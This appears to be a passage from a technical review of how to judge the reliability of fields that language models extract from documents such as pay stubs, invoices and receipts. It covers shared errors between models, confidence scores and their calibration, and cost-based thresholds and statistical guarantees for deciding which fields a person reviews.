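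Choosing models from different developers reduces shared errors only modestly. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, which read the models' judgments from their internal activations, pairs from different developers had an error correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 for pairs from the same family. Both models accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time instead of 9.8%, and a second way of reading the activations showed no improvement. The models in these tests made many errors, and at high error rates much of the overlap occurs by chance. For two extractors with 5% error rates, the formula gives a larger relative benefit, with shared errors falling from 2.0% to 1.5%.

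Adding models to an agreement check can make it worse. *When VLMs Trust Context* (2026) tests how models read text in photographs when the surroundings are misleading. Three models gave exactly the same answer for 474 of 781 images, and 18 of those answers did not match the printed text. Requiring a fourth model to agree removed 165 correct answers and none of the 18 wrong ones, so the error rate among accepted answers rose from 3.8% to 5.8%. Majority votes can have the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%.

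The most detailed evidence on business documents comes from *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (Gun, 2026). Four open-weight models searched 15,600 annual reports of US companies for numerical loan covenants, which are limits that a lender sets, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. All four read the same selected passages under the same rules and agreed on about 89% of the reports.

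Two other language models then read 420 of the reports in full. They confirmed the covenant in 138 of the 140 reports where all four earlier models had found one, and found a covenant in 16 of the 220 where all four had found none. From these and 50 other known misses, Gun estimates that about 5% of the unanimous "none" answers were wrong, and that all four models missed the covenant in about one in eight of the reports that had one.

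All 16 misses came from the shared rules. In five, the keyword rules had not selected the passage with the covenant. In eight, the prompt did not cover that kind of clause. In two, the limit was a formula, and a validation rule accepted only numbers. In the last, all four models correctly extracted a minimum interest-coverage ratio of 2:1, but the sentence ran across a page break, and their quotations left out the page number that fell in the middle of it. The software could not match the quotations to the text, so it discarded all four answers.

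Models' errors also overlap in ways that these rules do not explain. Gun asked 12 models from nine developers a related question about 500 documents and compared their answers with those of a stronger model. For the median pair of models, both differed from the stronger model on the same document 5.5 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Hard documents and the stronger model's mistakes could explain some of this overlap, although correcting seven of those mistakes left the ratio almost unchanged.

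Disagreement between models is still a useful signal. The readers found a covenant in 48 of the 60 reports on which the four models disagreed. But comparing outputs cannot reveal an error that all the outputs share, so Gun recommends reading a sample of the documents on which the models agree. For the benefits agency, this would mean reading some of the files from which both models extracted a weekly pay frequency.

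## Confidence scores for single fields and their calibration

An automatic check either passes or fails a value, and a wrong value that passes looks the same as a correct one. A confidence score instead rates the value, usually from 0 to 1. The score is useful only if wrong values tend to score lower than correct ones, and for many scores in use this tendency is weak.

### Ranking and calibration

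A confidence score ranks fields well if correct values usually score higher than wrong ones. It is calibrated if it matches the share of fields that are correct, so that about 90% of the fields scored 0.9 are correct. A score can have either property without the other.

The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct field has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, counting ties as half. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

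Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence scores are from actual accuracy. Software sorts the fields into bins by score, typically ten of equal width, and finds the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of fields that are correct. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of fields in each bin, so 0 is best. The Brier score is the average of (score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct field and 0 for a wrong one. It reflects both ranking and calibration, and lower is better.

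Suppose the benefits agency extracts gross pay from ten applications, with a confidence score for each value, and then checks every value by hand. The scores in this invented example rank the values well but are badly calibrated.

| Score | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | right | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |

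Six right and four wrong values make 24 pairs, and the right value has the higher score in 22 of them, so AUROC is 22/24 = 0.92. The five fields above 0.9 have an average score of 0.97, but only 80% of them are right. The other five average 0.87, and only 40% are right. Therefore

ECE = 0.5 × 0.17 + 0.5 × 0.47 = 0.32.

An agency that took the scores literally would expect 3% errors among the top five fields and would have 20%.

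Recalibration corrects confidence scores using fields whose correctness is known. The agency could replace every score above 0.9 with 0.80 and every other score with 0.40. The table compares these recalibrated scores with the original scores and with a score of 0.60 for every field.

| Score | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.315 |
| 0.80 or 0.40 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.200 |
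| 0.60 for every field | 0.50 | 0 | 0.240 |

A constant score of 0.60 is perfectly calibrated because 60% of the values are right, but it does not help find the four errors. Its Brier score is still better than that of the original scores. Recalibration lowered AUROC to 0.71 only because it gave fields in the same group identical scores. A method that keeps the order of the fields leaves AUROC unchanged, but it cannot improve a poor ranking, so good ranking is harder to obtain than good calibration. The ECE of 0 is too optimistic because the agency corrected the scores with the same ten fields that it used to measure them.

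### Token probabilities

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and computes a probability for each one. If it writes 1,150 in three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.62, software can turn these into one score by taking the first (0.99), the average (0.87), the lowest (0.62) or the product (0.61). The third token's low probability has little effect on the average and none on the first-token score.

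This choice matters greatly for long numbers. In *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records*, Munim, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to read land registers from Bangladesh and tested it on villages that were not in its training data. On index pages, AUROC was 0.946 with the lowest token probability, 0.949 with the product and 0.927 with the average, but 0.525 with the first token. Most errors were single misread digits, which often come later in the number. The researchers note that the first token was more useful than the average in another test, ConfBench, so an organisation cannot assume that one formula suits every kind of value.

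A token probability measures how strongly the model prefers a piece of text, given what it has read. If text recognition has already turned 1,150 into 1,750, the model copies the wrong figure with high probability. The probability is also high if the model copies the net pay into the gross pay field, because the characters are clear. Goh and Mueller (2026), in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, point out another weakness, that the same answer can be written in many ways. A model that divides its probability between "1150" and "1,150.00" looks unsure although both are right.

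Some suppliers do not provide these probabilities. Goh and Mueller could not get them for GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro when they ran their tests, and they report the same problem with Anthropic's models.

### The model's own stated confidence

Prompting for a confidence with each value works with any model, but the scores cluster near the top of the scale. Jin and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for the issue date of a broadcast confirmation. It returned 08/06/2020 with a confidence of 0.995, but the issue date was 07/21/2020. The date it returned was printed in the footer when someone made the copy.

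In *CARLAR Influence*, Choi, Paul and Singh (2026) of the bank BNY tested GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 243 cheques. A cheque states its amount once in numerals and once in words, but for these cheques the dataset listed two different amounts or left one blank. The models often returned the same amount for both. Expected calibration error (ECE) reached 0.93 on these cheques.

When a cheque's two listed amounts differ, a model that gives the same answer for both must have at least one wrong. If the researchers counted a cheque as right only when both amounts were right, the expected calibration error (ECE) is the models' average confidence in wrong answers. Each group contained only 22 to 55 cheques, so 0.93 is a rough figure. The obvious automatic check, comparing the two extracted amounts, would also miss these errors.

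### Why repeated sampling misses some errors

Software can also run the same extraction several times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and use the share of runs that return a value as that value's confidence score. If a blurred digit could be a 1 or a 7, five runs might return 1,150 three times and 1,750 twice, so 1,150 would score 0.6.

Now suppose the model mistakes net pay for gross pay because it misreads the stub's layout. All five runs use the same stub and prompt and make the same mistake, so they all return 940 and the score is 1.0. Sampling produces different answers when the model assigns a substantial probability to more than one. If nearly all the probability is on one answer, the runs will usually agree, whether or not that answer is right.

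Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked models general-knowledge and science questions 15 times each and separated the errors that a model repeated every time from those that varied. A standard measure of how much the answers differ in meaning detected the varying errors well, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 across four models. For the repeated errors, its AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, about as good as guessing or worse. On the science questions, larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones, so repeated sampling may become less useful for detecting errors as models improve.

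A different model is more likely to expose an error that one model repeats. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B did. The studies of shared errors in the previous section found more overlap but did not require both models to repeat the mistake in every sample. These questions tested memory, and two models reading the same ambiguous document may share more errors.

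### Evidence from the page

Conventional OCR software reports a confidence for each word it recognises. These scores help because OCR software measures legibility more directly than the extraction model does. However, a clearly printed net pay figure gets a high OCR confidence even when the extraction model puts it in the wrong field.

Confidence scores may be less informative when a language model does the text recognition. Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, altered characters in printed Ancient Greek and Arabic texts and compared five of these models with two traditional recognisers. All five strayed further from the displayed text than either traditional recogniser. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical Uruguayan documents, describes errors that read fluently but change the facts. A model that guesses from context may be confident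 because the text is plausible, even if the image is hard to read.

A value's position on the page can reveal errors that a legibility check misses. Jin and colleagues find the nearest word that could be a label, preferably to the left on the same line, and measure its distance from the value. They then retrieve up to 50 earlier documents with a similar layout and check where the same field usually appears. If net pay has been extracted as gross pay, its position will usually differ from that of gross pay on earlier stubs from the same employer. In the broadcast confirmation, the footer date was far from the usual place for an issue date, and its combined score was 0.083, although the model's stated confidence was 0.995.

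Grounding strength measures how well the page supports the value. A value that appears nowhere in the recognised text is suspicious, and one that appears in several places is ambiguous. Systems that mark a location for each value can also run OCR on that spot and compare the result with the value. This check catches a value that does not appear at the marked spot, but it misses a figure that is on the page but assigned to the wrong field.

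### Two different readings

A second reading gives more information if it is likely to fail in a different way from the first. Nitesh Kumar of the software company Perfios therefore designed ExtractConf, the system in *Beyond Logprobs*, to call the same model twice with different prompts. The first prompt asks for the value of each field, which pushes the model to fill in something even when the document has no answer. The second asks the model to list the values it finds on the page, which makes it less likely to invent values, but it can miss inconspicuous fields. If only the first call returns a telephone number, for example, the model may have invented it.

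Goh and Mueller's system, CONSTRUCT, checks extracted records with five calls to a second model, GPT-4.1 mini. Some calls score the whole record and others score each field. In one kind of call, the model lists the fields that look wrong, and the software gives those fields 0.1 and the rest 0.9, then averages these numbers with the other scores. In their example, an invoice is dated 12 February 2024 and totals $1,530.00, but the extracted record has 31 February and 1530.50. The date scored 0.03, the total 0.16 and the correctly extracted supplier 0.99.

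On four test sets and for all five extraction models, CONSTRUCT's scores separated wrong records and fields from correct ones better than token probabilities or simpler ways of asking a model to check. The researchers work for Cleanlab, which developed the method. They say they aim to detect errors, not to calibrate the scores. The values 0.1 and 0.9 are fixed choices, so a score of 0.9 does not mean that 90% of such fields are right.

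### Combining the signals

ExtractConf feeds 40 signals into a classifier, a program that learns from fields with known outcomes to predict whether a new value is right. Kumar used GPT-4o to extract fields from DocILE, a public collection of business invoices. Kumar then trained the classifier on 1,072 fields and tested it on 267, of which 73.3% had been extracted correctly.

| Score | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
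|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.705 | 0.245 | 0.253 |
| Model's stated confidence | 0.692 | 0.163 | 0.213 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.744 | 0.075 | 0.183 |
| Classifier with token signals only | 0.880 | 0.180 | 0.162 |
| Classifier with OCR signals only | 0.896 | 0.197 | 0.141 |
| Classifier without the second reading | 0.911 | 0.184 | 0.141 |
| Full ExtractConf | 0.928 | 0.199 | 0.136 |
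| Full ExtractConf, recalibrated | 0.926 | 0.034 | 0.094 |

The full system, which combines several signals, ranked fields much better than agreement among five samples did, but its scores were worse calibrated, as in the ten-field example. Recalibration cut its ECE from 0.199 to 0.034 with almost no loss in ranking quality. Only about 71 of the test fields were wrong, so the small differences between the four versions of the classifier could be due to chance.

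Kumar's best-known result is an accuracy of 99.1% in the top confidence band, 25.8 points above the base rate of 73.3%. He reports that this band covers 80% of the fields. That would be about 214 fields, but the test set has only about 196 correct values, so the accuracy could not exceed 92% even with a perfect ranking. An accuracy of 99.1% fits one error in 106 to 117 fields, or 40% to 44% of the set. The top band may well be very accurate, but it must be about half as large as the paper claims.

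Jin and colleagues combined 34 signals from three groups: legibility, layout, and validation, which includes rules and agreement with a second model. They tested the combination on three collections with two extraction models. Each cell of the table lists the AUROC for Qwen3.6-27B, then for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

| Documents | Stated confidence | Agreement among five samples | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
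| Real invoices (DocILE) | 0.736, 0.702 | 0.728, 0.660 | 0.911, 0.908 |
| Synthetic invoices | 0.614, 0.597 | 0.605, 0.544 | 0.990, 0.996 |
| Advertising order forms | 0.597, 0.550 | 0.629, 0.560 | 0.921, 0.934 |

The near-perfect result on synthetic invoices is probably due largely to their clean, regular templates. The researchers estimate that layout signals account for 49% of the combined score's behaviour and legibility signals for 39%. The most influential signal was the number of similar earlier documents, so the score depends heavily on whether a layout is familiar. The researchers expect few new templates in a bank, where the same forms recur, and they send documents with new layouts to a person if the score is low. But each test used documents from the same collection as the training data, so the tests don't measure how the score behaves on a new type of document.

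### What happens on new types of document

Harikrishnan and colleagues built VERDICT, which leaves the extraction model unchanged and uses a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to mark where each value appears on the page. A trained program then produces one score for the value and another for its location. The scores need to be separate because either the value or the location can be wrong when the other is right.

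The researchers trained VERDICT on mixed business documents and tested it on other documents of the same kinds and on two new types. The table shows results for the version that uses all signals, after the location model was trained further.

| Documents | Value AUROC | Value ECE | Location AUROC | Location ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 0.940 | 0.031 | 0.867 | 0.026 |
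| Notices of large shareholdings | 0.611 | 0.193 | 0.636 | 0.210 |
| Registrations of foreign agents | 0.783 | 0.354 | 0.739 | 0.229 |

On the shareholding notices, the value score was only slightly better than guessing. The same drop occurred on the same documents when the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced the extraction model, so the change of document type caused it.

Much of VERDICT's strength on familiar documents came from the location model's internal states, the numbers it computes while it writes its answer. These states still held useful information on new documents, but they related to correctness differently. A simple program that used them to judge locations on the notices had an AUROC of 0.493 when trained on the original documents and 0.911 when trained on notices. Comparing OCR text with the extracted value transferred better. A version of VERDICT that used only token probabilities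 and OCR comparisons reached 0.778 and 0.765 for location on the two new document types, higher than the full version.

Adjusting the scores with a small labelled sample of the new documents restored much of the location score's lost performance. With about 120 labelled fields, its AUROC rose from 0.641 to 0.905 on the notices and from 0.675 to 0.829 on the registrations. The value score's AUROC rose from 0.605 to 0.799 on the notices but fell from 0.841 to 0.745 on the registrations. Because the adjustment can make a score worse, an agency has to set aside some labelled fields to check whether it helped.

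One of VERDICT's results also shows that a confidence score can have a good AUROC and ECE and still be useless. Before additional training, the location model marked the right place for only 1.9% of the fields on the notices. The location score was correctly low for almost every field, so its AUROC was 0.980 and its ECE was 0.006, but it was above 0.5 for only 1% of the fields. AUROC and ECE therefore mean little unless the share of correct fields is also reported.

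The AUROC of the value score was also 0.050 to 0.133 lower when the schema had another field of the same type, such as a second date or name. If the benefits agency added net pay to its schema, gross pay and net pay would be such a pair.

Other studies suggest that the size of the drop depends on how much the documents change. ExtractConf, trained on invoices, had an AUROC of 0.858 and an ECE of 0.237 on receipts. Recalibration with labelled receipts cut the ECE to as little as 0.025. The token probabilities that Munim and colleagues used still ranked fields well in new villages, but those pages came from the same district and the same kinds of register.

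Language can also affect how well a confidence score separates correct answers from wrong ones. *Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding* (2026) covers a method that asks a model whether its answer is true and uses the probability of "true" as the score. The score's AUROC was lower in Chinese than in English for four of the five models, including some whose accuracy barely changed.

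### Sets of candidates with a chosen error rate

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a score. The organisation chooses an error rate, and the method makes the sets large enough that, on average, they omit the right answer no more often than that rate. *Beyond Accuracy* (Rombach and Mehdiyev, 2026) applied it to photographed shop and restaurant receipts.

Their model does not write values. It gives each word on the receipt one of 23 labels, such as "total" or "telephone number", so a set contains candidate labels for a word. The word "23.50" might get the set {subtotal, total}. The method has three steps:

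1. The researchers run the trained model on 100 receipts with known labels and record the model's raw score for the right label of each word.
2. They find the cut-off that 98% of these scores reach, for a chosen error rate of 2%.
3. For each word on a new receipt, they keep every label whose score reaches the cut-off.

On 472 new receipts, 98.3% of the sets contained the correct label. The sets averaged 1.38 labels, and 70% had a single label, which software could accept without human review.

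The guarantee applies to the average over all words, not to each field or receipt. Sets for product prices included the right label 99.5% of the time, but sets for tips did so only 93.1% of the time. On 41.44% of the receipts, the set for at least one word lacked the right label. A receipt has about 40 words. If the misses were independent, about 50% of receipts would have at least one, so the misses cluster to some extent.

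The sets quickly became less useful as the allowed error rate fell. At 1%, only 8.36% of the sets had a single label. At 0.5%, none did, and the average set had 12 of the 23 labels.

The guarantee also assumes that new documents resemble the 100 receipts used to set the cut-off. The test receipts came from the same collection, so the study did not test a change of supplier or layout. The researchers recommend recalculating the cut-off regularly with recent documents. They did not test language models that write values freely. Such models have no fixed list of labels, so the method would need another way to generate candidates.

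### What commercial tools report

Box returns a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each field, along with a level of low, medium or high. Its developer documentation describes the score as an estimate of how likely the value is to be correct, and suggests accepting values that score 0.90 or higher. That description implies that the scores are calibrated, but Box publishes no figures to support this and does not explain how its software computes them. It warns that a high score is no guarantee and advises customers to track how often high-scoring values are right. Box does not store the scores, so customers have to save them to track this.

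Extend, the extraction company whose researchers built RealDocBench, has offered two confidence scores per field. Its documentation page *Confidence Scores* describes one based on token probabilities and one based on OCR. Extend is phasing out the token score, and newer versions of its main extraction service return null for it. A customer's rule that sends fields with a low token score to review will never trigger on those versions, and the software gives no warning. The OCR score appears only if the customer turns on citations, which link values to their places in the document.

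Extend also describes a high score as a high probability of being correct, but gives no figures on how often high-scoring values are right. Its OCR score measures how reliably the software recognised the text, so it can be high for a clearly printed value placed in the wrong field.

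## Choosing which fields a person should review

An agency that has confidence scores still has to decide how low a score must be before a person checks the field. This cutoff depends on what a review costs and how much harm a wrong value would do, so it can differ from field to field.

### A threshold from costs

Let p be the probability that an extracted value is right, r the cost of a review, and L the expected loss if a wrong value stays in the record. Let d be the catch rate, the share of wrong values shown to a reviewer that the reviewer corrects. The value is wrong with probability 1 − p, and a review then prevents the loss with probability d. Review is worth its cost when

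(1 − p) × d × L > r,

which is the same as

p < 1 − r/(dL).

The right-hand side is the triage threshold, and the agency sends a field to a person if its p falls below it.

L is roughly the chance that an error changes the decision (s in the section on fixed rules) multiplied by the cost of a wrong decision. In the invented benefits case, a wrong denial costs the household $152.50 a month, or $915 if the agency takes six months to correct it. A misread digit in the gross pay causes a denial in 16 of 36 cases, so L is about $400, not counting wrong payment amounts. A wrong telephone number might cost $4 on average, because staff occasionally have to send a letter instead. If a reviewer costs $40 an hour and needs three minutes per field, r is $2. The table shows the resulting thresholds.

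| Expected loss from a wrong value | Threshold if reviewers catch every error (d = 1) | Threshold if they catch half (d = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 dollars (gross pay) | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| 40 dollars | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 4 dollars (telephone number) | 0.50 | 0, so never review |

A person should still review a gross pay figure that is 98% likely to be right, because the expected loss from accepting it is 8 dollars and a review costs 2 dollars. A telephone number that is only 60% likely to be right does not need review, because its expected loss is less than the cost of a review.

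A lower catch rate lowers the threshold. A reviewer who misses half the errors prevents only half the loss, so fewer reviews are worth their cost. The accepted fields are no safer at the lower threshold. An agency whose reviewers miss many errors may gain more from improving its reviews than from changing the threshold.

The rule goes back to work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, weighted the consequences of each decision, including the decision to reject a character, and derived the system with the lowest expected risk. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives Chow's rule in its modern form. A program should decline to answer when its highest probability is at most 1 − c, where c is the cost of declining divided by the cost of an error. For gross pay, c is 2/400, so the threshold is again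 0.995.

Lonkar derives a similar rule that uses the probability that a field is still wrong after review, which can include errors that reviewers introduce. If a reviewer catches every error but wrongly changes 1 in 200 correct values, the threshold for gross pay falls from 0.995 to 0.990.

The result also depends on whose losses L includes. State auditors measure SNAP payment errors by reviewing a random sample of households that receive benefits. A wrongly denied household is not in that sample, so its loss does not raise the state's error rate. A state that calculated L only from federal penalties would assign no value to preventing wrong denials.

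Finally, the rule treats p as a true probability, and scores near 0.995 are hard to verify. According to Lonkar, an organisation needs to check 2,995 fields and find no errors before it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%. For a limit of 0.5%, the same formula gives 598 fields. Both figures assume that errors are independent, but errors cluster within documents. An agency would therefore need to check about twice as many fields if its documents resemble the receipts in Gurram's study, described below.

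### One threshold for all fields

Many systems nevertheless use a single threshold for all fields. The insurance prototype in *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026) filters extractions at a default confidence of 0.7, and Box suggests accepting values that score 0.90 or higher. If reviewers catch every error, the cost rule gives a threshold of 0.7 when an error costs about 3.3 times as much as a review, and 0.90 when it costs ten times as much. An error in gross pay costs 200 times as much. With a threshold of 0.90, the agency would accept a gross pay figure that is 92% likely to be right, saving a 2-dollar review but taking on an expected loss of 32 dollars. It would also pay people to check telephone numbers that are 85% likely to be right.

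The same confidence score can also correspond to different levels of accuracy in different fields. *Automated Population-Level Audit Assurance via AI-Based Document Intelligence* (2026) reports an average confidence of 0.89 for the minimum payment on account statements and lower scores for dates, whose position on the page varies more. Auditors who checked the values found nearly all of them correct. A single threshold of 0.85 would therefore send more dates than minimum payments to review, even though the two fields were about equally accurate.

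Chow's rule assumes exact probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that a single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities are estimated with error, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, notes that several thresholds need more data and computation. The alternative is to recalibrate the scores so that one threshold works for every class. For extracted fields, recalibration solves only part of the problem, because a calibrated score does not measure how serious an error would be.

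A single threshold is therefore reasonable only if the scores are equally reliable for all fields and errors in any field are about equally harmful. An agency with too few labelled examples to set 12 thresholds can use two or three, for example one for the fields that determine the benefit, one for those that identify the applicant or the bank account, and one for the rest.

### A document's average or minimum score

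Some systems combine the field scores into one score per document and use it to decide whether a person reviews the document. An average can hide a single doubtful field. If 11 of the 12 fields in the benefits record score 0.99 and gross pay scores 0.40, the average is 0.94, so the document passes a threshold of 0.90 without review. The minimum is 0.40, so a rule that applies the threshold to the minimum would send the document to a person.

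Munim and colleagues use the lowest field score to decide how to review index pages from handwritten land registers. A page gets a quick check if every field scores at least 0.99, and a full review otherwise. In the quick check, a reviewer compares the values with the scan and confirms them by pressing one key. In the test villages, 52.8% of index pages qualified for the quick check, and 99.3% of those were completely right (all but 19 of 2,702). The rule sent 97.2% of all wrong pages to full review.

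The minimum works less well when one field almost always scores low. The full land records include a field of about 150 characters with the owners' names and addresses, and its score is the probability of its least likely token. Only 0.6% of these fields reached 0.99, so nearly every record needed a full review. When the researchers left this field out, 51.1% of records met that threshold, and 98.9% of those had every remaining field right.

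A timing study with four operators suggests that choosing which fields to review matters more for full records than for index pages. On index pages, a quick check was 3.3 times faster than typing and a full review was 2.9 times faster, so most of the saving came from having a draft to correct. On full records, a quick check was 4.7 times faster than typing and a full review was 1.9 times faster.

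Accepting a document only when every field passes a check can still let errors through if the check is weak. In *OCR-Based Field Extraction for Archaeological Pottery Metadata* (2026), software compared the output of four pipelines and accepted an image only when it could settle every field by agreement, a majority or a fixed rule for two-against-two splits. It accepted 254 of 450 images, and 4.5% of the fields in those images were wrong.

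The minimum also does not account for the cost of errors, because a doubtful telephone number sends the document to review just as a doubtful income does. It is better to compare each field's score with that field's own threshold and open the document if any score falls below its threshold. Once a reviewer has the document open, checking another field costs less. If that check costs 25 cents instead of 2 dollars, the threshold for gross pay rises from 0.995 to 0.9994, so the reviewer should check nearly every important field on that document.

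### Selective risk and the add-one rule

An organisation may not know what an error costs but may have a limit on how many errors it will tolerate. Coverage is the share of fields that the software accepts without review, and selective risk is the error rate among those fields. The table applies four thresholds to the ten invented gross pay values from the previous section.

| Lowest accepted score | Coverage | Wrong values accepted | Selective risk | Add-one estimate |
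|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 40% | 0 | 0% | 20% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 1 | 20% | 33% |
| 0.88 | 70% | 1 | 14% | 25% |
| 0.85 | 100% | 4 | 40% | 45% |

Raising the threshold from 0.88 to 0.95 increases selective risk from 14% to 20%, because it removes two correct values and keeps the wrong one. A stricter threshold therefore does not always lower the error rate.

The area under the curve of selective risk against coverage summarises the trade-off between the two, and a smaller area is better. On the invoices in *Beyond Logprobs*, the area was 0.145 for the average token probability, 0.138 for agreement among five samples and 0.043 for the full combination of signals. Agreement among five samples can take only a few values, which limits how finely a threshold can divide the fields.

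The observed error rate in a small sample can be low by luck. The add-one rule compensates by counting one extra accepted field and treating it as wrong:

(1 + wrong values accepted) / (1 + values accepted).

The rule picks the lowest threshold at which this estimate is within the limit. In the table, a limit of 25% gives a threshold of 0.88 and a limit of 20% gives 0.96. With a limit of 10%, no threshold qualifies, and the agency has to review every field. The estimate can be as low as 10% only if there are at least nine accepted fields and none has an error. For 1%, there must be at least 99.

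If future fields resemble the labelled ones, the rule keeps the expected selective risk within the limit. This expectation is an average over many repetitions, so an agency that sets a threshold once may still exceed the limit.

Munim and colleagues show the difference a safety margin makes. On 14 villages, the lowest threshold at which 99% of the accepted index pages were right was 0.965. On 15 other villages, this threshold accepted 70.2% of pages, but only 98.7% of those were right. A threshold with a statistical margin, 0.989, accepted 54.5% of pages, and 99.2% of those were right. Even with the 0.99 threshold in use, fewer than 99% of accepted pages were right in five of the 15 villages.

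### Three ways the rule fails on documents

Gurram tested the add-one rule on the 13,859 receipt fields from Claude Sonnet 5 described earlier. Automatic scoring had marked about half of them as correct. Each field's score combined five signals, including the model's stated confidence, agreement among three samples and how well the page supported the value. Gurram randomly divided the receipts in half 40 times, each time setting the threshold on one half with a 10% error limit and measuring the error rate on the other. Several of the diagnostic tests used an earlier set of 6,901 fields from the same collection.

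**Clustered errors.** The rule treats fields as independent, but fields on the same receipt tend to be right or wrong together. If the half of the data used to set the threshold happens to contain few bad receipts, the threshold will be too lenient. Selective risk averaged 10.5%, only slightly above the 10% limit, but it exceeded the limit in half of the divisions. When the rule set separate thresholds for many small groups of fields, the average rose to 12.2%, and risk exceeded the limit in 78% of the divisions.

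**Fitting the score and the threshold on the same data.** A flexible program that learns to combine signals performs better on the fields it learned from than on new ones. If the software also sets the threshold on those fields, the threshold is too lenient. With the threshold set this way, the rule accepted 41.6% of fields with an error rate of 12.7%, and exceeded the limit in 95% of divisions. When Gurram trained the program on some receipts and set the threshold on others, the rule accepted 26.6% of fields with an error rate of 9.2%. A simple formula with five weights barely had this problem, so an organisation may notice it only after adopting a more powerful method.

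**Tied scores.** A threshold must accept or reject all fields with the same score together. During one run, a software fault skipped the step that checks whether the text on the page supports a value, and recorded zero for that check on every field. The number of distinct scores fell from 1,702 to 257. The smallest group a threshold could accept was then the 245 top-scoring fields, of which 11.4% were wrong, so no threshold met the error limit. When Gurram set the result of this check to zero in the intact data, the coverage of a method with a stronger guarantee fell from 3.0% to 0.1%. The fault did not stop the run, and Gurram found it because coverage shrank when the amount of data doubled.

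### Four levels of guarantee

Gurram then compared methods that correct these problems to different degrees. The weaker methods limit the average error rate over many repetitions. The stronger ones provide certificates, which are guarantees that hold with at least 90% probability for the threshold actually chosen. Some methods sort the fields into three groups by how well the page supports the value, and set a separate threshold for each.

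| Guarantee | Score and thresholds | Coverage | Selective risk | Divisions above 10%, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error rate | Learned score, one threshold | 31.8% | 9.6% | 19 |
| Average error rate | Simple score, three groups | 21.2% | 9.5% | 14 |
| Certificate that assumes independent fields | Simple score, three groups | 17.1% | 6.8% | 1 |
| The same certificate, corrected for clustering | Simple score, three groups | 14.0% | 5.1% | 0 |
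| Certificate that assumes independent documents | Simple score, three groups | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0 |

The best coverage, 31.8%, still leaves more than two-thirds of the fields for a person to check. An agency using this method would also have an almost even chance of exceeding the limit with its own threshold. The rows use different scores, so the fall from 31.8% to 17.1% is not due only to the stronger guarantee.

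Only the document-level certificate matches the way errors occur, and at this sample size it is nearly useless. It accepted no fields in 19 of the 40 divisions of the data, and Gurram counted those as having no errors. In the others, coverage was about 11% and selective risk was 3.8%. The certificate limits the average error rate per document, so documents with many fields count no more than those with few. When Gurram fitted the score on fully separate data, coverage fell to 0.6%.

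A stricter limit reduces coverage further. With a limit of 5%, a version of the learned score accepted 12.4% of fields, with an error rate of 4.7%. The guarantees don't cover values that the model left out, because Gurram scored omissions separately.

### Other models and a human audit

When Claude Sonnet 5 extracted the fields, grouping them by page support raised coverage from less than 10% to 17.1% with the certificate that assumes independent fields. When the weaker models Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5-14B extracted fields from the same receipts, the certificates accepted at most 0.5% of fields, whatever the grouping. A likely reason is that the weaker models' stated confidence was much less informative, with an AUROC of 0.610 for Haiku and 0.684 for Qwen, against 0.845 for Sonnet.

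Grouping also reduced coverage on scanned English forms, where 67.6% of the fields were right. One threshold certified 28.0% of the fields, while three thresholds certified only 14.9%. Each group has fewer labelled fields than the whole set, so its threshold needs a larger safety margin. Grouping is therefore worthwhile only when the groups differ greatly in accuracy, as they did on the receipts.

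The learned score with one threshold carried over better to the two weaker models. Gurram fixed its settings in advance and ran it once on each. It accepted 16.7% of Haiku's fields with an error rate of 9.3%, and 14.9% of Qwen's with an error rate of 9.9%. The error rate stayed within the limit on average, but coverage was about half of Sonnet's. An agency that changes its extraction model can therefore expect a different review workload, even with the same error limit.

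Gurram also had three people check the automatic scoring in a blind audit of 149 accepted fields. They found two wrong, an error rate of 1.3% (95% confidence interval 0.2% to 4.8%) against the limit of 10%. Gurram attributes the gap to the automatic scoring, which marked some correct values as errors. But the 21% share of such mistakes reported earlier would lower an error rate of 9.7% only to about 8%, which is still outside the interval. The mistakes were probably concentrated among the accepted fields, because automatic scoring is more likely to be mistaken when it marks a value with strong evidence as wrong.

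In the audit, the accepted fields easily met the limit, so the method was too cautious when it rejected so many others. An agency that labels its calibration fields by hand might be able to accept more fields under the same limit.

### The acceptance gate in the bank study

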